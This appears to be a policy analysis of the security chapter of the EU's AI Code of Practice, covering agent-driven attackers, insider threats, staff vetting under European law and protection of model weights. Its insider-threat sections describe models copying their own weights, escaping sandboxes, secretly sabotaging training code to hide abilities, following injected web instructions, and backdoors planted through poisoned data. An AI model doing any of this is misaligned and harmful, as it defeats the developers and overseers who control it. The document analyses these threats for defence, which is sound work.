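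Published goals therefore need close reading. A company that promises to withstand "sophisticated attackers" could mean ten criminals or a thousand intelligence officers. A promise to meet SL3 is more precise, but the company may mean RAND's full benchmark or only the aim behind it. Some goals may also apply only once a model reaches a certain capability, because the Code lets providers phase in defences as capabilities increase.

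### When AI agents do the attacking

RAND and the Code's drafters measured attackers in people, months and money, assuming that these largely determine what an attacker can do. AI agents make that assumption less reliable. Suppose agents could do a month of professional hacking work for EUR 500 (an invented figure). EUR 1 million would then buy 2,000 person-months of work, more than the 1,200 that RAND assigns to a standard operation by a leading state-backed group. The attacker would still lack the state's spies, legal cover and wiretaps, but it would no longer be short of skilled labour.

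The Code's definition partly covers this. Its first element is an operation "roughly comparable to" ten professionals, which includes one person whose agents do the work of ten. But an operation must meet every element of the definition. One that costs EUR 1 million and does the work of 300 professionals is within the budget but far exceeds the stated capability, so it falls outside the defined minimum.

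A provider still has to plan for such an attacker if it belongs among the "other expected threat actors". The glossary's minimum stays fixed at its 2025 level, while the duty to plan for expected attackers grows as criminals become more capable. As agents improve, more of the requirement will depend on that general phrase, which leaves providers the most room for argument. A Signatory that copies the glossary definition into its goal and never revisits it will eventually be defending against an unusually weak attacker.

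Agents may also work much faster than people. The glossary's attacker spends several months on an operation, which gives a security team many chances to notice something unusual. If a group's agents could get through a company's outer systems in half a day, an alert left until the next morning might come too late. A goal based only on headcount and budget would not account for this, because speed is not a measure of strength in either the Code's definition or RAND's categories.

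Defenders can also use agents to look for flaws before attackers do and to watch networks around the clock, so the overall balance between attackers and defenders is uncertain. But RAND's 2024 estimates are probably out of date for some kinds of attack. RAND marked several kinds, including deceiving staff and attacking AI software, as likely to change very rapidly.

An attacker's team size and budget in euros remain useful for comparing one company's goal with another's. To stay meaningful, these figures need a date and a description of what the attacker can achieve, such as how many unknown software flaws it could find in a month or how quickly it could move from one stolen account to the next. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A provider can add the date and description to its own goal without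 waiting for the definition to change, because Measure 6.1 sets only a minimum.

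## Insider threats from staff, contractors and models

Every Security Goal must also cover threats from inside the company. The Code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive organisational resources, "and/or accidental model leakage". The definition therefore covers a planted spy, a model that copies its own weights, and an engineer who shares the wrong folder by mistake.

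### People with access

The glossary's examples of human insiders are senior management, senior researchers, "other disgruntled employees" and people who have infiltrated the company for industrial espionage. Their access to sensitive resources makes them insiders, whatever their job or motive. Those resources include more than the weights, so someone who can read the company's security plans is an insider even if they have never had access to a model.

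Insiders can also include people a Signatory doesn't employ, such as outside evaluators. The Code requires Signatories to give these evaluators adequate access to their models, but "without prejudice to" the background checks in Appendix 4.4, so an evaluator who needs to work directly with the weights may have to pass a check first.

The Code's definition of insider threats has no team size, budget or time limit, unlike the one for outside attackers. A company that leaves foreign intelligence services out of its Security Goal must therefore still plan for an agent whom such a service has placed in its research team. The drawback is that the AI Office has no standard for judging whether insider defences are strong enough. Controls that catch a careless thief may miss a trained spy, and the definition covers both.

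The glossary's definition of insider threats includes senior management, so it can cover a chief executive who tells an engineer to copy the weights to a private drive. The operation must be hostile, but the Code doesn't define that word, and chief executives sometimes have good reasons to order a copy, such as the opening of a new data centre. A workable test is whether the copy follows the company's own procedures, with an approved location, encryption and an entry in the registry of copies. A drive that the chief executive intends to take to a new venture fails that test. The chief executive's approval isn't enough to make the copy legitimate, because Measure 8.1 also gives responsibility for systemic risk to a supervisory body such as the board.

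### Background checks and training

Appendix 4.4 sets four objectives and lists one measure for each.

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights from hostile people who seek work-related access | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage this access |
| Make people aware of insider threats | Training on how to recognise and report them |
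| Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration | Sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage to training and use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |

ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, also counts four requirements on insider threats. Other parts of Appendix 4 also help against them, including periodic integrity tests of staff and a limit on how many people have direct access to the weights.

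Background checks cover people with read or write access to the weights because read access lets someone copy them and write access lets someone alter them. The phrase "might reasonably obtain" extends the checks to people such as a system administrator who has no access today but could grant it to herself. The Code does not specify what a check should include or how often to repeat it, and European employment and data-protection law limits what an employer may ask.

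The objective concerns people trying to gain inside access, so a company could meet it by screening new hires and anyone moving into a sensitive role. Screening does little to stop an employee who turns against the company later. RAND's experts thought bribery would often work against a company with basic security, and a bribed employee may have had a clean record when hired.

The measure also leaves out people who can change the training data or code but cannot access the weights. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples might be able to sabotage a model without having the access that triggers a check.

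The Code doesn't specify who should receive the training. Colleagues are often best placed to notice odd behaviour, so it makes sense to train everyone who works near sensitive systems. Training may be the only one of the four measures that helps in the case of the chief executive's private drive, because the engineer who receives the order has to recognise the problem and report it to someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Measure 8.3 supports this indirectly, since its indicators of a healthy risk culture include reporting channels that staff actually use.

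### Two prosecutions

Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

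In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the theft conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing.

The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for almost a year. A background check at hiring would probably not have prevented it, since the employee began his secret dealings with the Chinese companies while already at Google. The case supports repeating checks and watching for unusual copying.

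The second case is still open. On 9 October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was installed. The complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room.

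The former OpenAI engineer in the bugging case has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI said it had no indications that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). He later left custody on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

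If the allegations are true, Alfozan was an insider threat in the Code's sense, since he worked in the building and could use the company's internal tools. But it is unclear whether Appendix 4.4 would have required a background check on him. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he worked on a product team, so he may not have had the access that triggers a check.

The evidence in the complaint comes largely from cameras and computer records. ABC News reports that footage placed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, and that OpenAI, after finding the recorder, added a camera that filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. Appendix 4.4 lists neither cameras nor reviews of such records.

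As far as anyone has established, neither case involved model weights, so they are little evidence of how well companies protect weights. They do suggest that an insider may find it easier to take documents and conversations, which the Code protects much less.

### Accidental leaks

An engineer might share the weights with a colleague through a cloud storage folder and leave the folder open to anyone who has the address. The second part of the definition covers accidents like this, even though the engineer isn't hostile.

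Apart from training, the measures in Appendix 4.4 would hardly help here. The controls on stored weights in Appendix 4.2 are much more useful. If the file is encrypted and the key is kept elsewhere, a stranger who downloads the file cannot use it, and the security team could receive an alert about the copy within minutes.

Including accidents also means a company can decide whether its defences should have covered an event without first working out anyone's motive. An engineer could deliberately leave the storage bucket open so an accomplice could take the weights, then call it a mistake.

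If a stranger downloads the weights, this meets the glossary's definition of exfiltration, which includes access by an unauthorised actor. Measure 9.3 treats exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a Signatory must report to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. If the logs show that nobody opened the bucket, the event is better described as a near miss, though it may still give the company reason to update its Model Report.

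### AI models as insiders

A running model produces output, usually text, and cannot by itself open the files that contain its weights. The risk arises when other software runs that output as commands. In a coding agent, for example, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model receives the result. To copy itself, a model would need commands that can reach the stored weights and a connection to send them through. The glossary's definition of self-exfiltration covers "access or transfer", so a model that accesses its own weights in secure storage may meet it even if nothing leaves the company.

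A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach. One type is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk, memory and network card. Software outside the virtual machine controls which real resources these connect to. A company can give an agent a virtual machine that contains only the files for its task, with no password for the weight store and no route to the internet. If the agent deletes everything or runs malicious code, the damage should stay inside the virtual machine.

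Isolated code execution is a broader term. In one common form, the program runs on an ordinary operating system that blocks its access to most files, connections and system functions. This starts faster than a virtual machine, but the program usually shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in that core may let the program escape the isolation.

In either case, the weights should be outside the sandbox. The model can run on one group of servers and its commands on another. If the weights are inside the sandbox, the barrier may stop them from leaving the company but does not stop the model from reading them.

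Sandboxes fail because of software flaws and setup mistakes, as several tests in 2026 showed when models reached real outside systems. They also weaken as agents become more useful, because an agent that can download software, send messages and edit shared code has more ways out than one that can only run calculations.

A coding agent with write access to the training code is harder to deal with. Its access makes it an insider threat only if there is also a hostile operation. The Code doesn't define hostile behaviour by a model, but its purpose favours judging what the model does, since nobody can reliably establish what a model intends. Secretly changing the training code so that the next model hides certain abilities would count as hostile. An ordinary bug would not, even if it weakened the next model's refusals, though the Code's other commitments would still apply. If an outsider plants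 instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, the agent's access makes the attack an insider threat as well as an outside one.

The Code's definition of insiders can cover an AI agent regardless of who developed it. The definition uses the term "AI model", which includes models of every kind, while "model" alone means a systemic-risk model. A small coding assistant bought from another company can therefore be an insider. The sandbox measure refers only to "models", so read literally it does not apply to that assistant, although the Security Goal still does.

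A sandbox would not stop an agent from sabotaging training code, because editing that code is the agent's job. The Code's listed check for sabotage would not find the change either if the agent left the data alone and altered how training scores the model's answers. The Code's objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage to training by any method, so a company that lets agents edit training code needs other controls, such as having a person or an unrelated model review each change before it takes effect.

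### What a check of training data can find

Someone who tampers with training data may want to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers will not see this behaviour unless they happen to use the trigger.

Poisoning a model can take surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each of these contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

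The models in the experiment were much smaller than today's frontier models, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant, so getting a model to write subtly insecure code only for certain users may take more documents or more skill. But an insider may be able to add documents after the filtering, or put them in the much smaller data sets used for fine-tuning, whereas an outsider has to put them on the web and hope that a developer collects them and doesn't filter them out.

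Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal so few documents. If 250 out of 250 million are poisoned, someone who reads 100,000 chosen at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Automated checks can cover the whole set, and they work well for some kinds of tampering. A company can compute a digital fingerprint of each approved file and check it again just before training, since any change to the file changes the fingerprint. This finds a swapped file but not a document that was already poisoned when the company approved it. Filters can also look for random text or phrases that recur suspiciously often, which would probably catch the documents in the experiment.

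Poisoned training data is much harder to find when it looks ordinary. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although a reviewer checking them for suspicious content would have found only numbers. The effect appeared when both models were built from the same starting model, which is common when a company uses one of its models to produce training data for the next.

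Companies can also scan the finished model for backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and used this to recover likely triggers without knowing them in advance. This scan is a useful addition to the listed check because it doesn't require finding the poison in the data, though it cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

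### Controls missing from the list

Appendix 4 doesn't list a two-person rule, under which nobody can copy or decrypt the weights without a second person's approval. This is a serious omission, because such a rule protects against insiders who have passed a background check. If one in 200 people with access were willing to steal the weights, both members would be willing in only about one in 40,000 randomly chosen pairs. The benefit is smaller if one approver can put pressure on the other, so neither should report to the other or to the person asking for the copy. The rule also slows work, so it is easier to justify for copying a whole model than for routine research.

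The Code also doesn't require continuous monitoring of staff, though it does require software that detects suspicious activity on all networks and devices. That software may miss an insider who uses only permissions they already have. Closer monitoring could track changes in a person's working pattern, finances or travel, but it would produce many false alarms. In a company with 2,000 employees, two of them spies, a system that caught both spies but wrongly flagged 5% of the other employees would flag about 100 innocent people. Such monitoring would also be intrusive, and European law restricts it.

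The best reply to both criticisms is that Appendix 4 is a minimum. If one administrator could copy the weights alone and unnoticed, the company would struggle to show that it had met its Security Goal.

This reply is right about the law, but it leaves the AI Office to argue each case without a defined insider against which to judge a Signatory's measures. Other companies' practice may help, because the Code defines "appropriate" measures partly by best practice, meaning what providers of systemic-risk models accept as working best. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the company's controls. One company's practice is not a general standard, but if most frontier developers required two-party authorisation, a Signatory that did not would need to explain what it does instead.

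## Limits on vetting and monitoring staff under European law

Three of the Code's measures require a company to gather information about its staff: background checks on people who can access the model weights, "periodic personnel integrity testing", and software that looks for suspicious activity on all networks and devices. In Europe, three bodies of law limit how a company can do this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of information about identifiable people, national employment law adds further restrictions, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including at work.

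These limits affect some providers much more than others. The GDPR applies to personal data that a company handles in the context of an establishment in the EU. It normally doesn't cover an American company's vetting of an engineer in San Francisco, but Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, has to follow it for most of its staff. An American provider could avoid much of the difficulty by denying its European staff access to the weights, though its European offices could then do less research.

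### What the GDPR requires

Under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, which includes collecting and storing it. The three that could plausibly support vetting are the employee's consent, a legal obligation on the company, and the company's legitimate interests. Article 5 also limits the data to what the purpose requires, so a company checking whether an engineer has stolen trade secrets would not need her divorce papers.

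Article 10 sets a stricter rule for criminal records. A company may process data on convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. An employer with a valid legal basis under Article 6 may therefore still have no right to collect a criminal record, depending on the country.

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sex life. Someone checking an engineer for links to a foreign intelligence service could easily collect several of these kinds of data. The Court of Justice held in a 2022 Lithuanian case that even a spouse's name can count, because it may reveal sexual orientation. One exception covers obligations under employment law, but only where EU law, national law or a collective agreement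 authorises the processing and protects the employee. Even if the threat of espionage is real, a rule barring everyone with Chinese relatives from accessing the model weights would also risk unlawful ethnic discrimination.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. Monitoring every employee's computer almost certainly requires one, because European data-protection authorities treat systematic monitoring as a sign of high risk and consider employees vulnerable to their employer. If the company cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data-protection authority before it starts monitoring.

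### Whether the AI Act creates a legal obligation to vet

Providers have a practical reason to prefer "legal obligation" as their ground. An employee can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but that right does not extend to processing that the law requires. The argument for this ground is:

1. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act legally obliges a provider to protect its model adequately.
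2. Protection is adequate only if the provider vets the people who can reach the weights.
3. Vetting is therefore necessary to comply with a legal obligation, so Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR permits it.

Article 55 imposes a legal obligation, and Article 6(3) of the GDPR allows EU law to be the source of one. It is harder to show that adequate protection requires vetting, because Article 55 does not mention staff or checks. The Code mentions both, but it is voluntary, and signing it does not create a legal obligation for a company. By contrast, the implementing rules for NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, expressly provide for background verification at some digital companies.

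It is also hard to describe any particular check as legally necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that providers can comply with the Act without following the Code. Even Signatories can substitute other measures for those in the Code.

The provider's best answer is that a general security duty would achieve little if companies could not choose how to carry it out. Recital 45 of the GDPR supports this, since it does not require a separate law for each act of processing. A company's protection would hardly be adequate if it let people copy its weights without confirming who they were. "Legal obligation" may therefore support basic steps such as verifying identity and logging who opens the weight store. It is a weak ground for looking into someone's criminal convictions or private life. Even if a court accepted that ground, Article 10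 would still require a law with safeguards before the company could process criminal records, and Article 55 of the AI Act contains no such safeguards.

### Legitimate interests and consent

Legitimate interests give a provider a stronger legal basis. The provider must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and establish that the employee's interests or fundamental rights do not override it. Preventing the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a serious interest that the public shares. Recital 49 of the GDPR also expressly recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

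The main advantage of this ground is that the company must justify each check for each role. Checking a former colleague's reference may be proportionate for someone who can copy a whole model, but not for a designer who never works with the weights. The drawback is that an employee can object because of her particular situation, and the company must then show compelling grounds for continuing.

Employee consent is usually not a valid legal basis for vetting or monitoring, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and few people feel free to refuse an employer who controls their pay and promotion. Employees may also withdraw consent at any time, so a spy could lawfully opt out of monitoring that depended on it. For criminal records, consent alone does not satisfy Article 10 unless national law makes it sufficient. Consent works best where refusal has no adverse consequences, for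 example if an engineer can take an equally good post without access to the weights.

### National employment rules and the Court of Justice

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. Two rulings have limited this power.

The first case, C-34/21, arose in the German state of Hesse, where pupils could follow classes by video during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 press release, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education*. The dispute was over whether teachers had to consent to the streaming. The Court held that a national rule counts as "more specific" only if its content is particular to employment and distinct from the GDPR's general rules, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies notion of more specific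 rules*. If a rule fails this test, the national court must still consider whether it provides a legal basis under another article of the GDPR, as the law firm Wiggin explains.

The ruling matters beyond schools because section 26(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act uses much the same wording as the Hessian rule. That section lets employers process data necessary for hiring someone or carrying out the employment relationship, which adds little to the GDPR. German employers who used to rely on it now generally need a ground in Article 6 as well. Their legal basis for handling criminal records under Article 10 is also less certain since the ruling.

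The second case, *MK v K GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-65/23, 2024), concerned a collective agreement. A German company had moved employee data to its parent's server in the United States to test new personnel software. Its agreement with the works council, the employees' elected representative body, allowed ten categories of data, such as names and work telephone numbers. The chairman of the works council complained that the company had also sent salary details, tax numbers and his marital status. German labour courts had largely given such agreements some leeway, but the Court rejected that approach, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*. An agreement must meet the requirements of Articles 5, 6 and 9, and courts can review it fully.

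A provider therefore cannot make an excessive check lawful by getting a works council to agree to it. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee EUR 200 in compensation for the loss of control over his data, as Bird & Bird's *Germany* reports. The same award to each of 2,000 employees would cost EUR 400,000. Fines could be much larger. The GDPR's maximum for unlawful processing is EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This exceeds the AI Act's maximum for a provider with inadequate security.

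### The human-rights test for monitoring

The Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than companies, but national courts must protect employees' private lives in disputes with private employers. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company had recorded an engineer's messages on an account that it had asked him to open for customers. Its 45-page transcript included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother, and the company dismissed him for private use of its computers. The Court found a violation of Article 8 by 11 votes to 6, because the Romanian courts had not properly examined several questions:

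- whether the employer had told him in advance that it might monitor him, and how;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow;
- whether the employer had a legitimate reason, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences the monitoring had for him;
- whether he had adequate safeguards against abuse.

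The kind of detection software the Code lists can probably pass this test if the company sets it up carefully. The software typically records which programs a computer runs, which files it opens and where it connects. A company can tell staff about the monitoring, limit who sees the records, and read the contents of messages only when an alert gives it a specific reason. Software that stores every keystroke is much harder to defend. The Code's words "all networks and devices" do not justify installing monitoring tools on employees' private phones, since the company can keep those phones off its network instead.

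Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket was losing up to about EUR 25,000 a month. Its manager told staff about the visible cameras but not about hidden ones aimed at the tills, and after ten days of filming the company dismissed 14 employees. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8, by 14 votes to 3. It accepted that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, together with substantial losses, could justify the failure to warn staff, but said that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing was not enough.

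A provider whose logs show that someone has copied part of a model could cite this ruling to defend a short, targeted investigation. The ruling gives little support to monitoring all researchers secretly and indefinitely. Providers might object that waiting for suspicion makes more sense for grocery theft than for theft of weights, because a single theft of weights is irreversible. That is a good argument for continuous logging that employees know about, which the ruling does not prohibit.

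### Whether integrity tests are lawful

The Code does not define "personnel integrity testing". Samwald and colleagues list it as a way of validating the company's defences against insiders, so its purpose is to test those defences rather than each employee's honesty. A company could have a tester pose as a colleague and ask for an unapproved copy of the weights, then count how many people refuse and report the request. The company can meet the Code's objective with results for whole teams rather than individuals, which makes the exercise much easier to justify under the GDPR.

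Offering an employee a fake bribe is legally riskier. It secretly tests one person's character, may pressure her into misconduct she would not otherwise have considered, and could end her career. If the employer had no prior suspicion of her, a court would probably find the test disproportionate. Lie detectors have the further problem of poor accuracy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that they were completely unsuitable as evidence in criminal trials, and an employer would struggle to show that using one was necessary.

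Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An AI interviewer that judges loyalty by how nervous someone sounds would therefore probably be illegal, even if the company called it an integrity test.

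### Rules in Germany, France and Ireland

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical equipment to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers detection software on staff computers. Section 94 also requires the council's consent to standard staff questionnaires. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, so an employer can eventually overcome a refusal, but this may take months. These rights apply only where employees have elected a works council.

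German employers may ask about a conviction only if it is relevant to the job. Applicants may lie in response to an unlawful question without legal consequences, so broad questionnaires are unreliable as well as risky. Only the person concerned can obtain the ordinary certificate of good conduct, and it generally omits a single minor fine.

The Federal Labour Court also restricted secret monitoring in a 2017 ruling. A company had told its staff that it would log their use of its systems, then installed software on a web developer's computer that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The court refused to let the company use the results to support his dismissal, because the company had no specific suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it installed the software.

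In France, an employer must consult the staff committee before introducing employee monitoring but does not need its consent. The Labour Code also requires that questions to applicants have a direct and necessary link with the job, and it prohibits collecting information by methods the employee does not know about. Only the person concerned can request the criminal-record extract that employers may see, which lists mainly serious sentences. An employer with a good reason can ask to see the extract but should not keep a copy. In December 2024, the French data-protection authority fined a property company EUR 40,000, partly for using software that measured inactivity and took screenshots of employees' computers.

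Ireland, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ staff, has no general equivalent of the German works council's veto. Section 55 of its Data Protection Act 2018 allows the use of criminal-record data in several situations, including with explicit consent, which must be genuine, or where the use is necessary and proportionate for a contract. The police vetting system mainly serves organisations working with children and vulnerable adults, so an AI company cannot normally use it for researchers. Section 4 of the Act also prohibits employers from making applicants request their own police files and hand them over.

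### Software that scores staff for insider risk

Security products that combine records of logins, downloads and working hours into a score for each employee may be high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI intended for decisions about the terms, promotion or termination of employment, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. If a high score leads the company to remove a research engineer's access to the model weights, it changes what she can do in her job and may lead to her dismissal, even though a provider could argue that the score evaluates neither her performance nor her behaviour.

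The exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act for systems that pose no significant risk would rarely cover AI systems that assess staff, because it never applies to profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour. Ordinary malware detection is different because its intended purpose is to find malicious software, not assess people, even though its logs reveal what staff do.

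Under the Digital Omnibus, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. An employer will then have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, inform workers and their representatives before using it, and assign competent people to oversee it. An AI company that builds its own scoring tool will also have a provider's more extensive duties, such as risk management and technical documentation. A system in use before that date is generally covered only once its design changes significantly.

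The GDPR already limits such scores. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others draw strongly on it. A security manager who approves every suspension the software recommends would therefore provide little protection. The manager needs the time, evidence and authority to disagree.

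### An engineer in Munich

Suppose a Signatory with a works council plans to give one of its research engineers in Munich write access to the weights of its strongest model. Appendix 4.4 calls for a background check before she gets access.

| Check | Position | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, qualifications and past employment | Open | Ask only for what the role requires and tell her which sources the company will contact |
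| Outside work and financial interests in competitors | Open, within limits | The works council must approve a standard questionnaire |
| Convictions for data theft, espionage or fraud | Conditional | Ask only about offences relevant to the access |
| Certificate of good conduct | Conditional and legally uncertain | Needs a basis under Article 10; inspecting it without keeping a copy reduces the risk |
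| Public professional profiles | Conditional | Stay with job-related information and tell her about the search |
| Credit history | Usually barred | Debt may make bribery easier, but a full report reveals much that is irrelevant |
| Logging of her access to the weights | Conditional | Inform her and obtain the works council's agreement |
| Religion, party membership or family plans | Barred | Irrelevant to the access, and largely protected by Article 9 or equality law |
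| Secret keystroke recording without suspicion | Barred | Disproportionate under the Federal Labour Court's 2017 ruling |

State security vetting would be much more thorough, but German law reserves it for posts such as those with access to official secrets, so the company cannot order it just because its model is valuable. The company can ask her about relevant convictions, verify her career history and log her access, which should expose a false identity or an obvious conflict of interest.

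### When the law blocks a listed check

Measure 6.2 eases most conflicts of this kind by letting companies substitute other measures. The Code gives organisational context and digital infrastructure as examples of reasons for substituting, and a legal prohibition is at least as good a reason. For the engineer in Munich, the company could skip the certificate of good conduct and apply a two-person rule to any copying or alteration of the weights. It would then explain in its Model Report why this protects the weights as well as the check would have.

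The earlier drafts had no "where permitted by law" clause for background checks either. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included the checks among its minimum measures and tied them to an American government standard on personnel screening, which may explain why they fit European employment law so poorly. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept that standard but made the checks an "illustrative example", and its preamble said the Code should be read together with applicable EU law. The final text made the checks a listed measure again, though providers may substitute another measure. It also no longer covers people who only have access to associated assets such as training code, so employers have fewer people to check.

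Elsewhere, the Code does make exceptions for other laws. Measure 9.2, for instance, allows redactions in incident reports where EU law requires them. Appendix 4.4 has no similar clause, but it doesn't oblige anyone to break the law, since a voluntary code cannot override the GDPR or national legislation. Without an explicit clause, though, security teams may overlook these laws and copy an American vetting programme into a European office.

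## Protecting stored, transported and running model weights

Appendix 4.2 of the Code covers where copies of a model's files are, how the company encrypts them, and who can get near the machines that hold them. All of the appendix's six objectives concern "unreleased model parameters", but the Code's glossary does not define "unreleased".

### What "unreleased" means

Appendix 4.2 protects unreleased parameters, which include the weights of models that customers can already use online. "Unreleased" describes the parameters, not the model. Under Commitment 6, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, security mitigations apply to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". METR's August 2025 sample framework makes the same distinction between unreleased weights and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

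The everyday reading would also end protection on launch day, a bad time because the provider then copies the weights to many more servers and outsiders start to learn what the model can do.

Model weights can be held outside the provider's own facilities and still be unreleased. For example, a provider might install its model in a bank's data centre under a licence. The public cannot download those weights, so they are still unreleased and the provider has to protect them in a building it doesn't run. If a provider publishes one version of a model and keeps a stronger version private, the private version's weights are also unreleased.

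### Keeping track of every copy

Suppose a company has just trained a model with one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte. During training, the cluster saved many intermediate versions so that a breakdown would not destroy months of work. Engineers copy the finished weights to long-term storage, and a second site keeps a backup. The evaluation team and the team that compresses the model to make it cheaper to run also want copies. Within a few weeks there may be dozens of copies.

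Appendix 4.2 requires accountability for every stored copy of the weights, through a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them. The registry must be secure because a thief could use it to find the weights. It works best if the storage system creates entries automatically, since a list that engineers fill in by hand will miss copies made in a hurry, such as when fixing a fault.

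The other controls depend on a registry of where the weights are stored, although the registry itself doesn't prevent theft. RAND calls it critical to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other security measures require this first. It also warns that one less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. The Code is weaker than this because it requires a company to know where its copies are but doesn't limit how many it makes.

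The company must also prevent unauthorised copying of weights to unmanaged devices. The Code doesn't define "unmanaged device" either, but in security the term ordinarily means a device whose software and settings the company does not control, such as an employee's own laptop. The Code's listed measure is to manage access on every device that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

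Model weights are large files, so an alert that automatically cuts the connection could stop most of the copy from leaving. Sending one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. But the listed alerts don't cover copying between two managed devices, so an intruder could move the weights to a less closely watched company server without triggering one. The limits in Appendix 4.3 on how fast data can leave partly fill this gap.

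### Encryption and the keys

The Code lists encryption "with at least 256-bit security" for weights in storage and in transit. Large files normally get symmetric encryption, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the data. A 256-bit key is a random number with 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 2 × 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one. A thief therefore has to steal the key or a decrypted copy of the weights.

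"256-bit security" refers to the strength of the whole method, which can be lower than the length of the key. An ordinary secure internet connection may encrypt data with a 256-bit key, but the two computers often agree on that key using a method that provides only about 128 bits of security. That is still far too strong to break by guessing, but it falls short of the Code's wording. A provider can avoid the problem by encrypting the weights before sending them and not sending the key over that connection.

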